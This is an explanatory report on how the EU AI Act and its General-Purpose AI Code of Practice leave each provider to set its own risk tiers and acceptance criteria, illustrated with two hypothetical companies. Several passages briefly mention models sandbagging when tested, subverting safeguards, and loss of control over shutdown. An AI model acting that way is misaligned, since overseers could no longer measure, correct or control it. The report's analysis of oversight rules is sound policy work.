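# Who sets the limits of acceptable risk under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

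## What does the AI Act leave to the Code of Practice, and why is that called co-regulation?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook meant to help companies that develop general-purpose AI models comply with the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which came into force in August 2024. General-purpose AI models are large models that can write text, program and answer questions, and other companies build their own products on them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and organisations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), which announced the final text on 10 July 2025.

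The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate the risks those models pose to society at large. It contains no figure, scale or test for how much of that risk is tolerable. The Code supplies much of the missing detail, but it leaves each signatory to define its own risk levels and its own criteria for accepting them.

The Act calls a company a *provider* if it develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company based in California is also a provider once it offers its model in the Union, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules. A provider that signs the Code, or one of its chapters, is a *signatory*. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It has no separate legal identity, and wherever the Act mentions the AI Office, it legally means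 the Commission. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states and advises on how to apply the Act. A Scientific Panel of independent experts can send the Commission a formal warning about a particular model.

### Four duties and no level

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties under Article 53 of the Act, mostly about documents: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data. Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" have four more. In the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, they must

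- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, and the sources of those risks, whether they lie in the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, together with possible corrective measures;
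- protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The most important duty is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and its scope depends on what counts as a *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) sets three conditions, all of which must be met. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, through the companies that build on a model and sell the result. A model that could guide a layperson through making a pathogen, and that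 is built into thousands of applications, comes much closer to this definition than recruitment software that treats applicants unfairly, a harm that other parts of the Act deal with.

The word "significant" in the definition determines only whether a risk belongs to the category that a provider has to assess. Neither the definition nor Article 55 specifies whether the provider may release the model after assessing the risk.

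Suppose tests show that a new model gives real help to people planning attacks on computer networks, and the provider adds filters that make such help half as frequent. The provider has mitigated the risk, but Article 55 contains no standard for deciding whether it has done enough. Of the article's four duties, only the one on cybersecurity includes the word "adequate".

The Act does set limits of this kind for AI *systems*, meaning finished applications as opposed to the models inside them. It sorts systems into four levels of risk, the highest of which is called "unacceptable". The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices at that level, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of the internet to build face-recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or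 child sexual abuse material, follows in December 2026. The common statement that the AI Act prohibits unacceptable risk is therefore correct for certain uses of AI, but the Act has no equivalent prohibition for models. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that the Act classifies systems and models separately, using lists of practices and domains for systems and an assessment of impact for models. One likely reason for the difference is that a parliament can define and ban a known practice such as social scoring much more easily than the dangerous abilities of a model that nobody has trained yet.

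### Two things that go by the name of threshold

Discussions of the Act often obscure this gap because people use "threshold" to mean both the point at which the duties apply to a model and the point beyond which a risk is too great.

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so falls under the four duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. The consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51* still has this threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training when they wrote, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a thousand such chips would need roughly a year to reach 10^25. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act put the cost of such a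 training run in the tens of millions and explained that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models at any given time.

The line is less rigid than it looks. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that its model lacks the capabilities in question after all. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. It can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. And it has the power, indeed the duty, to move the line when technology makes that necessary. (A lower figure, 10^23 operations, also circulates. In its guidelines the Commission uses it as a rough sign that something is a general-purpose model at all.)

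In *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the Berlin think tank interface, Soder and Prović (2025) counted about 33 models above the threshold in July 2025 and compared this with the 5 to 15 providers the Code's drafters had in mind. The mismatch is smaller than it first appears, because one provider can have several models above the threshold. It has probably grown since, though, as the computation that goes into leading models was increasing about fourfold a year in the years before 2025.

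Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training computation as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, although it does not measure danger. A company can calculate the figure at little cost and estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as data centre owners can check it. The figure also correlates with what a model can do, but only loosely. Some models trained with a great deal of computation may pose little risk, some trained with less may pose a lot, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that a compute threshold should generally not determine which safeguards a model needs. For that, they propose thresholds based on tests of what the model can do.

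Heim and Koessler find the Act largely consistent with this advice, and it is as far as the filter goes. But a filter of this kind needs a second threshold, at which the closer look leads to a decision, and the Act does not contain one. In the rest of this report, "compute threshold" always means the 10^25 figure. The Code calls the levels of risk that a provider sets *risk tiers*.

### Why the legislator turned to a code

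Soder and Prović describe the choice as a solution to an old regulatory problem. Detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months are obsolete before they apply, but broad rules leave companies unable to tell how to comply. The Act uses broad phrases such as "state of the art". In EU product law, the usual next step is to ask the European standardisation bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn broad requirements into technical standards. That tends to take years, and the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply on 2 August 2025, one year after the Act came into force, when no standard for them existed. Drafting the Code took about eleven months.

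The Act therefore treats the code as a stopgap. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested for a particular law.

Braun and Harasimiuk mention two arguments for soft law in the AI Act. Legislation lags behind the technology, which they call the "pacing problem", and private companies hold most of the technical understanding needed to write good rules. The second argument matters more for the question of acceptable risk, because even a faster legislature would have to ask developers what their models can do.

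Politics probably also influenced the decision to use codes of practice. None of the opening positions of the Commission, the member states and the European Parliament provided for such codes on general-purpose models. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations on the Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed untested rules for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. The compromise text then included codes of practice. The negotiators met behind closed doors, so the connection is likely but unconfirmed.

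Article 56 of the Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, sets out how a code should be drawn up and what it should cover. The AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate" the drafting. It may invite providers to take part, while civil society, academics and other experts may support the process. On systemic risk, a code should identify the type and nature of the risks and set out measures and procedures for assessing and managing them, in proportion to their severity and probability. *Recital 116*, an explanatory passage in the preamble reproduced by the European Commission, adds that codes should help to establish a taxonomy of systemic risks. The legislator neither set a level of acceptable risk nor instructed the drafters of the Code to set one, which left them free to pass the decision to each provider.

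The finished Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, the only one that deals with Article 55, is for the few providers with the most advanced models.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites Article 113(b) for this date. The Commission promised that, for the first year, if signatories did not carry out every commitment at once, the AI Office would regard them as acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including through fines. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

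### Co-regulation and its neighbours

Legal commentators commonly describe this arrangement as co-regulation. Verfassungsblog applies the term to the procedure in Article 56, and Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, an article about one of the Code's drafters, describes the Code as "a co-regulatory instrument" rather than formal EU law. Older definitions of co-regulation in EU documents require more than cooperation between industry and government.

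The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) defines co-regulation as a mechanism through which a legislative act entrusts recognised parties in a field, such as companies, employers and unions, non-governmental organisations or associations, with achieving objectives the legislator has defined. Those parties may conclude voluntary agreements on the practical arrangements. The Commission checks the drafts against EU law and forwards them to Parliament and Council. The act has to provide for what happens if someone breaks the agreement or if it fails. A committee report in the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* file proposed that Parliament refuse any legislation involving co-regulation that lacked explicit provisions for verification and for calling the matter back to the legislator.

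The agreement also ruled out co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake. Applied literally, that would exclude much of Article 55. Harm to fundamental rights is part of the definition of systemic risk, and how much danger a society should accept is a highly political choice. But the institutions concluded a new agreement, the *Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making* (2016), well before the AI Act, so the 2003 agreement is better evidence of what they once thought co-regulation was suited to than of any rule the Act might have broken.

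The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), which revised the EU's rules for television and video services, gives a more recent definition. It describes co-regulation in its minimal form as a legal link between self-regulation and the national legislator. Industry and public authorities share the regulatory role. The authorities recognise the scheme, audit its processes and may fund it, and the state can intervene if the scheme misses its objectives. The preamble calls a "legislative backstop" an important success factor, meaning that companies are more likely to follow a code when a law could replace it. *Article 4a* of the revised directive requires codes to have broad acceptance among the main stakeholders, clear objectives, independent monitoring, and effective enforcement with proportionate sanctions.

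In *self-regulation*, by contrast, companies and associations adopt their own guidelines and are responsible for monitoring and enforcing them. According to a report in the Council of Europe's *Self- and Co-regulation*, private rules can complement what the state does under both approaches, but the power to legislate and punish must stay with the state.

*Harmonised standards* also involve private drafting, by standardisation bodies at the Commission's request, but they have a different legal effect. A provider that meets such a standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats it as complying with the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

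Two further models come from the academic study of regulation. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described *enforced self-regulation*, in which each company writes rules for its own operations and a public agency scrutinises and approves them. The company's own compliance staff do most of the monitoring, and breaking the approved rules is a breach of law. Ayres and Braithwaite distinguished this from co-regulation, by which they meant an industry association regulating its members under some government oversight. They liked enforced self-regulation because the rules could fit each company and change quickly. They also conceded that companies might write rules that evade the spirit of the law, and that the agency would have to review a great many sets of rules.

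Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named *management-based regulation* in a 2003 article. Under this approach, the regulator intervenes at the planning stage, requiring each company to analyse its own hazards, choose its own measures, write them down and follow them, rather than prescribing a technology or a result. Food-safety law works partly in this way. Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach suited fields in which companies differ a lot and the regulator has trouble measuring the outcome it cares about. Its weakness is that a company can produce the plan and change nothing else.

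The 2018 directive encourages member states to use codes of conduct to reduce children's exposure to advertisements for food and drink high in salt, sugar or fat. The table uses this example to show who would do what if a country tackled such advertising in each of the five ways. Only the row on co-regulation resembles the directive's approach. The row on standards is somewhat forced, because harmonised standards normally concern products.

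| Approach | What the law lays down | Who works out the detail | Who checks, and with what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Nothing on food advertising | Broadcasters and food companies agree on a code | Their own association, which can reprimand or expel members |
| Co-regulation | The goal: children should see fewer such advertisements | Broadcasters and food companies agree on a code | The media authority recognises and audits the code; if exposure does not fall, the state steps in |
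| Harmonised standard | A general requirement not to aim unhealthy food at children | A standards body defines "unhealthy" and how to measure it | The authority presumes that a broadcaster who meets the standard complies |
| Enforced self-regulation | The goal, and a duty on each broadcaster to write its own rules | Each broadcaster, subject to the authority's approval | The broadcaster's compliance staff; a breach of the approved rules is an offence |
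| Management-based regulation | A duty to study which advertisements reach children and to plan against it | Each broadcaster, in its own plan | The authority inspects the plan and whether the broadcaster follows it |

### Where the Code fits

The Act and the Code together have most of the features of co-regulation. The legislator set the objectives in Articles 53 and 55, and people outside the legislature worked out the detail. The AI Office and the AI Board then had to assess whether the Code covered the legal obligations and publish their finding, which was favourable, in August 2025. Article 56 also contains a backstop of the kind the media directive recommends. If no code had been ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found the Code inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules of its own.

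The Code fits the 2003 definition less closely in two respects. Under that definition, the parties affected by the law reach an agreement among themselves, whereas independent experts wrote the Code and the AI Office organised their work. The definition also lets the elected legislature see the draft, but under Article 56 the Commission and representatives of national governments verify the Code, and the European Parliament has no formal role. The first difference may reassure anyone who worries about companies writing their own law. The second is harder to welcome because it excludes the institution with the clearest electoral mandate from the only formal check on the text.

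Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Code is not self-regulation, because the AI Act's duties bind every provider, whether it signs or not. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The Code is similar in this way to the codes of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (interface, 2025) describes those codes as formally voluntary tools within a framework of hard law, with legal consequences in practice.

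The Code also lacks the force of a harmonised standard. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, in Article 55 and in the parallel passage of the European Commission's *Article 53*. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* wrongly extends that presumption to companies that follow the Code. A signatory may use the Code to demonstrate that it complies, but the Commission may disagree.

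The relationship between the Code and each signatory is different, and it matches management-based regulation almost exactly. The Safety and Security chapter requires each signatory to draw up a Safety and Security Framework, which Soder and Prović call "essentially a risk management protocol". In it, the company documents how it will identify, assess and mitigate risks, and defines in advance the tiers at which it will act. The conditions that Coglianese and Lazer named are also present. The companies differ in what they build and how they release it, and no regulator can directly observe how much a model has changed the likelihood of harms such as a biological attack.

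It also has some enforced self-regulation, since each company writes its own rules, backed by a public authority that can impose fines. But Ayres and Braithwaite's model depends on an agency approving each company's rules before they count. Under the Act, the AI Office and the Board assess the Code, which is the same for every company, and no provision requires them to approve a particular company's Framework before the company relies on it. In the advertising example, the authority has approved a document that requires every broadcaster to decide how many sweet-drink commercials are too many and to give reasons, but it has not approved any broadcaster's number.

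There is little experience to show how well co-regulation works. In the media directive's preamble, the legislator asserts that self- and co-regulation have proved able to deliver a high level of consumer protection, but it was judging a policy it was about to extend. Verbruggen's *Private Regulation in EU Better Regulation* (2017) examined the EU's efforts since 2002 to encourage private regulation and judged that the ambition had remained "a paper reality". The codes envisaged by the directive also deal with matters like the advertising of snacks and alcohol, where a public authority can count the commercials and bodies such as the World Health Organization have already published a nutrient profile for distinguishing between foods. For the risks in Article 55, the companies had to develop comparable criteria themselves.

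## How does a provider define risk tiers and decide that a risk is acceptable?

The Code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives companies a procedure for developing those criteria. The chapter has ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. The most important one here is Measure 4.1, under which the company sets out how it will decide what risk to accept. Most of the other measures either supply the evidence for that decision or require the company to record it.

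The company has to write its rules down first, in its Safety and Security Framework. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must contain, among other things,

- the risk tiers and any other acceptance criteria, with reasons for them;
- an outline of the safeguards the company would need at each tier;
- a forecast of when the company expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached, for example as a range of dates;
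- an account of whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model and, if so, how.

It must also describe who in the company is responsible for each part of this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines this division of responsibility at length.

The company must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has crossed the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The notification itself can take up to two weeks, so a company new to these duties has about six weeks at most to decide how much risk it accepts. Confirming the Framework means only getting the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require.

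With the Framework in place, the company assesses each model in four steps (Measure 1.2). It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The company must complete this full process at least once before release and repeat it whenever it has reason to believe that its earlier conclusion no longer holds. For its most capable models on the market, it must also normally repeat the process every six months. In between, it runs lighter tests at "trigger points" it chooses. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, suggests trigger points such as each doubling of the effective computation used in training, or just before a model receives new tools.

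### From a list of dangers to an estimate

Measure 2.1 requires the company to list possible risks, starting from the types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk. An appendix gives examples, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, harm to "non-human welfare" and the concentration of power. The company considers these alongside what it knows about its own and similar models, then decides which of them are systemic risks posed by the new model. It may conclude that none are.

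For four risks it has no such choice. Appendix 1.4 calls them *specified systemic risks*, and every signatory has to assess them:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** The model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to develop or much more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
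- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

For each risk on its final list, the company develops scenarios for how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2). In one of METR's examples, an AI system finds weaknesses in the networks that run a power grid and attacks several substations at once, cutting power to large cities for more than a week.

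The provider then analyses the risk, drawing partly on evidence that isn't specific to the model, such as the scientific literature, records of past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews (Measure 3.1). The rest of the evidence comes from *model evaluations*, which test what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what it could do with the tools and access it will have in use (Measure 3.2). These tests must be at least state of the art, which the Code's glossary defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond industry best practice.

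A poor test result can understate a model's abilities. The testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools, or it may perform worse when it detects that it is being tested, which specialists call *sandbagging*. Appendix 3 therefore requires *elicitation*, the technical work of getting the best performance out of a model. The company's testers must be at least as good at this as the attackers in the scenario would be. As a rough guide, the appendix gives them at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

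Next, the company models the pathways from the scenarios to harm (Measure 3.3) and estimates the probability and severity of that harm (Measure 3.4). Under the Code, the company can express this estimate, for example, as a percentage probability and a sum in euros, as "unlikely" combined with "high impact", or just as "moderate". Two companies could therefore both follow Measure 3.4 and produce estimates that nobody could compare.

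Under Measure 3.5, a provider continues the analysis after release by collecting user feedback, running channels for reporting problems, offering rewards for finding flaws, and monitoring forums and known malware. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, an article in the German trade press, the AI Office told signatories at a meeting in July 2026 that this monitoring can include analysing how people use a model, and that the findings can inform several steps of the assessment. A company that predicted mostly harmless use would have to compare that prediction with its own data.

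### What makes a tier

At this point the company has an estimate of the risk, and an outsider might expect the Code to ask whether the estimate is too high. Measure 4.1 takes a different route. For each identified risk, the company has to define *risk tiers*, and these must meet three conditions:

1. The company defines them in terms of what models can do. It may add what a model tends to do, risk estimates or other suitable metrics.
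2. They are measurable.
3. At least one tier lies beyond what the model has reached.

So the company doesn't have to define its tiers by the probability and severity of harm it has estimated. It only has to consider them when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies this as a peculiarity of the field. Established risk-management standards typically base acceptance criteria on explicit methods for determining a tolerable level of risk, whereas AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which particular safeguards become necessary.

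A company can at least test a model's abilities, but the same ability can be more or less dangerous depending on who has access to the model, how well potential victims protect themselves, and what attackers could already do without it. A tier based on ability alone stays the same when any of these factors changes.

In METR's template, for example, the cyber tier covers models that could carry out damaging attacks on their own, at no greater cost than human experts would charge. To make this measurable, METR sets the threshold at solving, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The biological and chemical tier covers models that significantly raise a non-expert's chances of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Because nobody can test that directly, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does about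 as well on biological proxy tests as certain existing models whose developers had already applied extra safeguards as a precaution.

METR warns that the Code does not prescribe any of these definitions, and that the safeguards METR lists for each tier may not be sufficient. METR left the definition for harmful manipulation blank.

This gap matters because the Code requires companies to define tiers for the four specified risks. For any other risk, a company may use other appropriate acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A company that can't divide discrimination into measurable levels of capability can therefore judge it another way, but it must still define tiers for manipulation, which seems hardly any easier to measure.

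The requirement that tiers be measurable also assumes that suitable tests exist. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six well-known public benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of risk. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and another 31.2% its general reliability. No question dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or the autonomous development of AI.

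That finding is less serious than it sounds, because the six benchmarks mostly tested general knowledge, common sense and social bias. METR's template lists several specialised tests for the abilities that Prandi and colleagues found untested, including RepliBench for self-replication and RE-Bench for AI research. But METR also cautions in the template that benchmark scores don't map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm, so a tier can be measurable and still be set at the wrong level.

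The same results can also produce different scores. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, 2026) grouped 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four specified risks and tested 18 models. When they scored the models by their worst results instead of their average, the scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Measure 4.1 does not specify which method a company should use. For a risk such as a biological attack, where one successful route is enough, an average seems hard to defend.

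### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires a company to apply a *safety margin* when it compares a test score with a risk tier. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas.

The source of the risk can change after the assessment, for example if the model becomes more capable because someone connects it to better tools. The assessment itself may understate the risk if the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, and the company may know that its earlier assessments were too optimistic. The safeguards may also become less effective if users circumvent them or switch them off, or if the model itself subverts them.

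The Code contains no figure for the margin and no method for calculating one. The margin doesn't have to be a number, although a number makes its effect easier to see.

### One model, two companies

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have developed equally capable models. Both measure cyber offence with the same fixed set of hacking exercises, and each model solves 38% of them.

Alder's Framework starts its cyber tier at 50%. Alder adds 7 points because it suspects that its testers did not elicit the model's full capabilities, and another 8 for improvements after release, such as better tools.

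38 + 7 + 8 = 53

With the margin included, Alder's model is in the tier, so Alder must put in place the safeguards its Framework lists for this case. These might resemble the ones in METR's template: identity checks for customers who want advanced cyber functions, monitoring for criminal use, and filters that block harmful answers.

The model remains in the tier because filters do not make the underlying model less capable, and it would still solve 38% of the exercises without them. In the second round, Alder has to establish whether the safeguards make the risk acceptable despite the model's ability. Alder considers the uncertainty about safeguards at this stage, which is why the sum did not include it. Appendix 3.3 requires Alder to test how well the filters withstand deliberate attempts to get around them, and the tests must be more thorough the more its decision depends on the filters.

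Birch adds the same 15 points and also gets 53%, but its tier starts at 60%, so its model is below the tier. Birch's Framework therefore doesn't require the tier's safeguards, and Birch can release the model without them if it also finds the other risks and the overall risk acceptable.

The size of the margin can matter as much as where the line is set. Alder's model scored 12 points below the 50% line, so a margin of 11 points would have kept it out of the tier, and the Code doesn't specify whether 11 or 15 points is right. Birch's line would have no effect without a margin of at least 22 points. Both results also depend on how hard the exercises are. With a harder set, both models might have solved 20%, and neither company would have had to do anything.

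Both companies may be complying with the Code. Each has defined its tiers by ability, can measure them, and has applied a margin. Each also has a tier its model hasn't reached, provided that Alder has one above its first. If Alder doesn't, it must add one. Whether both lines are also "appropriate", as Measure 4.1 demands, depends on the reasons the companies give. A company must describe its tiers and also justify how its use of them *ensures* that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Birch would have to explain why a model that solves 59% of the exercises needs none of those safeguards, and Alder would have to do the same for a model that solves 49%.

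### What follows from the decision, and what stays open

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, the company may go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or if the company can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must act before proceeding. As necessary, it must hold the model back, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it. It must also add safeguards, and identify, analyse and judge the risks again. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a law article, summarises this as a duty to restrict or refrain from deployment. But the measure also covers the model's development and use, including use by the company itself, so a company that finds a half-trained model too dangerous cannot simply finish it and keep it in-house.

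But the strict rule depends on the word "acceptable", which the chapter never defines, although the glossary explains "appropriate", "best practice" and "including". The glossary describes acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, so the meaning of "acceptable" depends on the company's own Framework.

A company does not have to label any tier "unacceptable". It must have at least one tier that its model has not reached, and must outline the safeguards it would need there, but it does not have to name a level of ability at which it would stop regardless of safeguards. When a model reaches the highest tier, the company has to define a new one above it. METR's template points this out for biological and chemical weapons, where developers had already treated some models as possibly dangerous enough for the first tier. A company can therefore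 keep adding tiers to its Framework, each with stronger safeguards, without ever setting a limit. That would be reasonable if adequate safeguards existed for every level of ability, but nobody has shown that they do.

Measure 4.1 requires the company to judge all the risks together as well as one by one, but the Code also does not prescribe how to judge the overall risk. Judging them together makes sense because a model might be just short of the tier for cyber offence, for biological weapons and for loss of control at the same time. METR collects a few possible methods from other publications. One is to set limits on outcomes, such as "No more than 10% chance per year" that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Such a limit would be closer than a capability tier to what most people mean by acceptable risk, because it states how likely the harm may be, but it would also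 be far harder to verify.

Companies may also judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds compared with a baseline such as the models already on the market. If Birch has released its model without safeguards, Alder could argue that its equally capable model adds hardly any danger. The argument is sound for a single release, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each developer measures its model against the latest baseline and the total risk rises without anyone noticing. Measure 4.1 has no rule on such arguments. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office took the position at the July 2026 meeting that marginal-risk clauses may apply only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements of evidence and procedure.

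The main limit on a company's freedom here is the required standard of quality. The Framework has to be state of the art and the tiers have to be appropriate, and the glossary ties both terms to what leading developers and researchers are doing. A company with far looser tiers than its competitors would have to justify the difference. But if all the leading companies had loose tiers, the comparison would be of little help.

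### Changing the rules

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define their risk tiers in advance. It acknowledges that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk, but argues that the criteria prevent them from freely adjusting it before a release. Verfassungsblog likewise describes the criteria as the provider's own and "pre-determined".

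The advance commitment is valuable, but CSET's conclusion is too strong, because the company can change its Framework. Measure 1.3 requires updates "as appropriate" and does not prohibit an update that moves a tier upwards. Alder could raise its line from 50% to 60%, and its unchanged model would drop out of the tier. Alder would have to record the update in a changelog, with a version number, a date and an explanation of how and why it changed the Framework. It would also have to give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it (Measure 1.4).

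It is unclear whether Alder could do this just before a release. Measure 1.1 requires a provider to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, and this arguably means the version that applies to that model. Measure 1.3 sets no separate waiting period for updates. If the two-week rule covers only the original Framework, Alder could confirm the higher line on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and tell the AI Office on Friday.

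There are good reasons to let companies change their risk tiers. A test may turn out to be too easy, or new evidence may show that an ability is less dangerous than people thought. If companies couldn't correct such mistakes, they would probably set vaguer tiers. The Code makes these changes visible to the AI Office and requires the company to explain them. This doesn't stop a company from relaxing its rules just before an important release, but it does create a dated record of the change.

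The company must also review its Framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework, or its own compliance with it, has been or will be seriously undermined. A serious incident with a similar model is one such ground. In the review, the company assesses whether its processes are appropriate for its models, now and over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed the Framework. It must list every departure, with reasons, and plan remedies if more are likely.

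This exercise is demanding if a company carries it out honestly. But the company reviews itself, and Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office automatic access only to the Framework and its updates. The AI Office would probably have to ask to see a review that led to no update.

### The shortcut for similar models

Large developers release many models, and not all are more capable than the last. Appendix 2 therefore allows lighter treatment for a "similarly safe or safer model". For each risk, the company compares the new model with a *safe reference model*.

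A model can serve as the reference if it has passed the full assessment and the AI Office has received the report on it, or if it was on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025. In both cases the company must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

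The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the company foresees no materially different scenario of harm. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error, on suitable lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of the abilities relevant to the risk. Third, the company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk. The company may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk, but it must allow a wide enough margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

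If a model qualifies, the company does not need to have independent external evaluators assess it before release or give outside researchers special access to it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company also does not have to update the model's report every six months or publish a summary of it.

This shortcut is sensible for a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model, since a second full round of testing would cost a lot and reveal little. Two features of the shortcut are more questionable. Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without ever having gone through the Code's assessment, so calling them "safe" means only that the company has no reasonable grounds to think otherwise. A company could also release a series of models, each more capable than its reference by an amount the company considers immaterial, and use each one as the reference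 for the next. Appendix 2 does not clearly rule this out. The company's duty to consider the material increase in risk applies to each comparison separately, so it may miss a material increase that builds up over several models.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if an incident shows it is more dangerous than the company believed. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Models that relied on the comparison can apparently stay on the market in the meantime, unless the company has other reasons to consider their risks unacceptable.

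### Outside testers

For models that do not qualify for the shortcut, Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators in addition to the company's own testers. Under the glossary's definition of independence, evaluators may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need significant expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models, and suitable protection for confidential information. The AI Office held a workshop on what these requirements should mean in practice and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

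Under a second exception, a company may proceed without external evaluators if it searches early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat their absence as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the example, Alder might add a few more points to its margin. The exception is understandable, since few people are qualified to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents, but it means that external testing may be missing in the fields with the fewest experts.

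After release, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can use the second version to see what an attacker could do after getting past the filters. The company chooses the evaluators using criteria it must publish. It may not retaliate against them for their findings, provided they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

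All of these outsiders test the model. An external evaluator might find that Alder's model can solve 47% of the exercises rather than 38%, which would be an important correction. Appendix 3.5 does not call for the evaluator to judge whether 50% is a sensible starting point for the tier. The company has to report whether and how the evaluators' input informed its decision, but it does not have to follow their advice.

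### Who sees the reasoning

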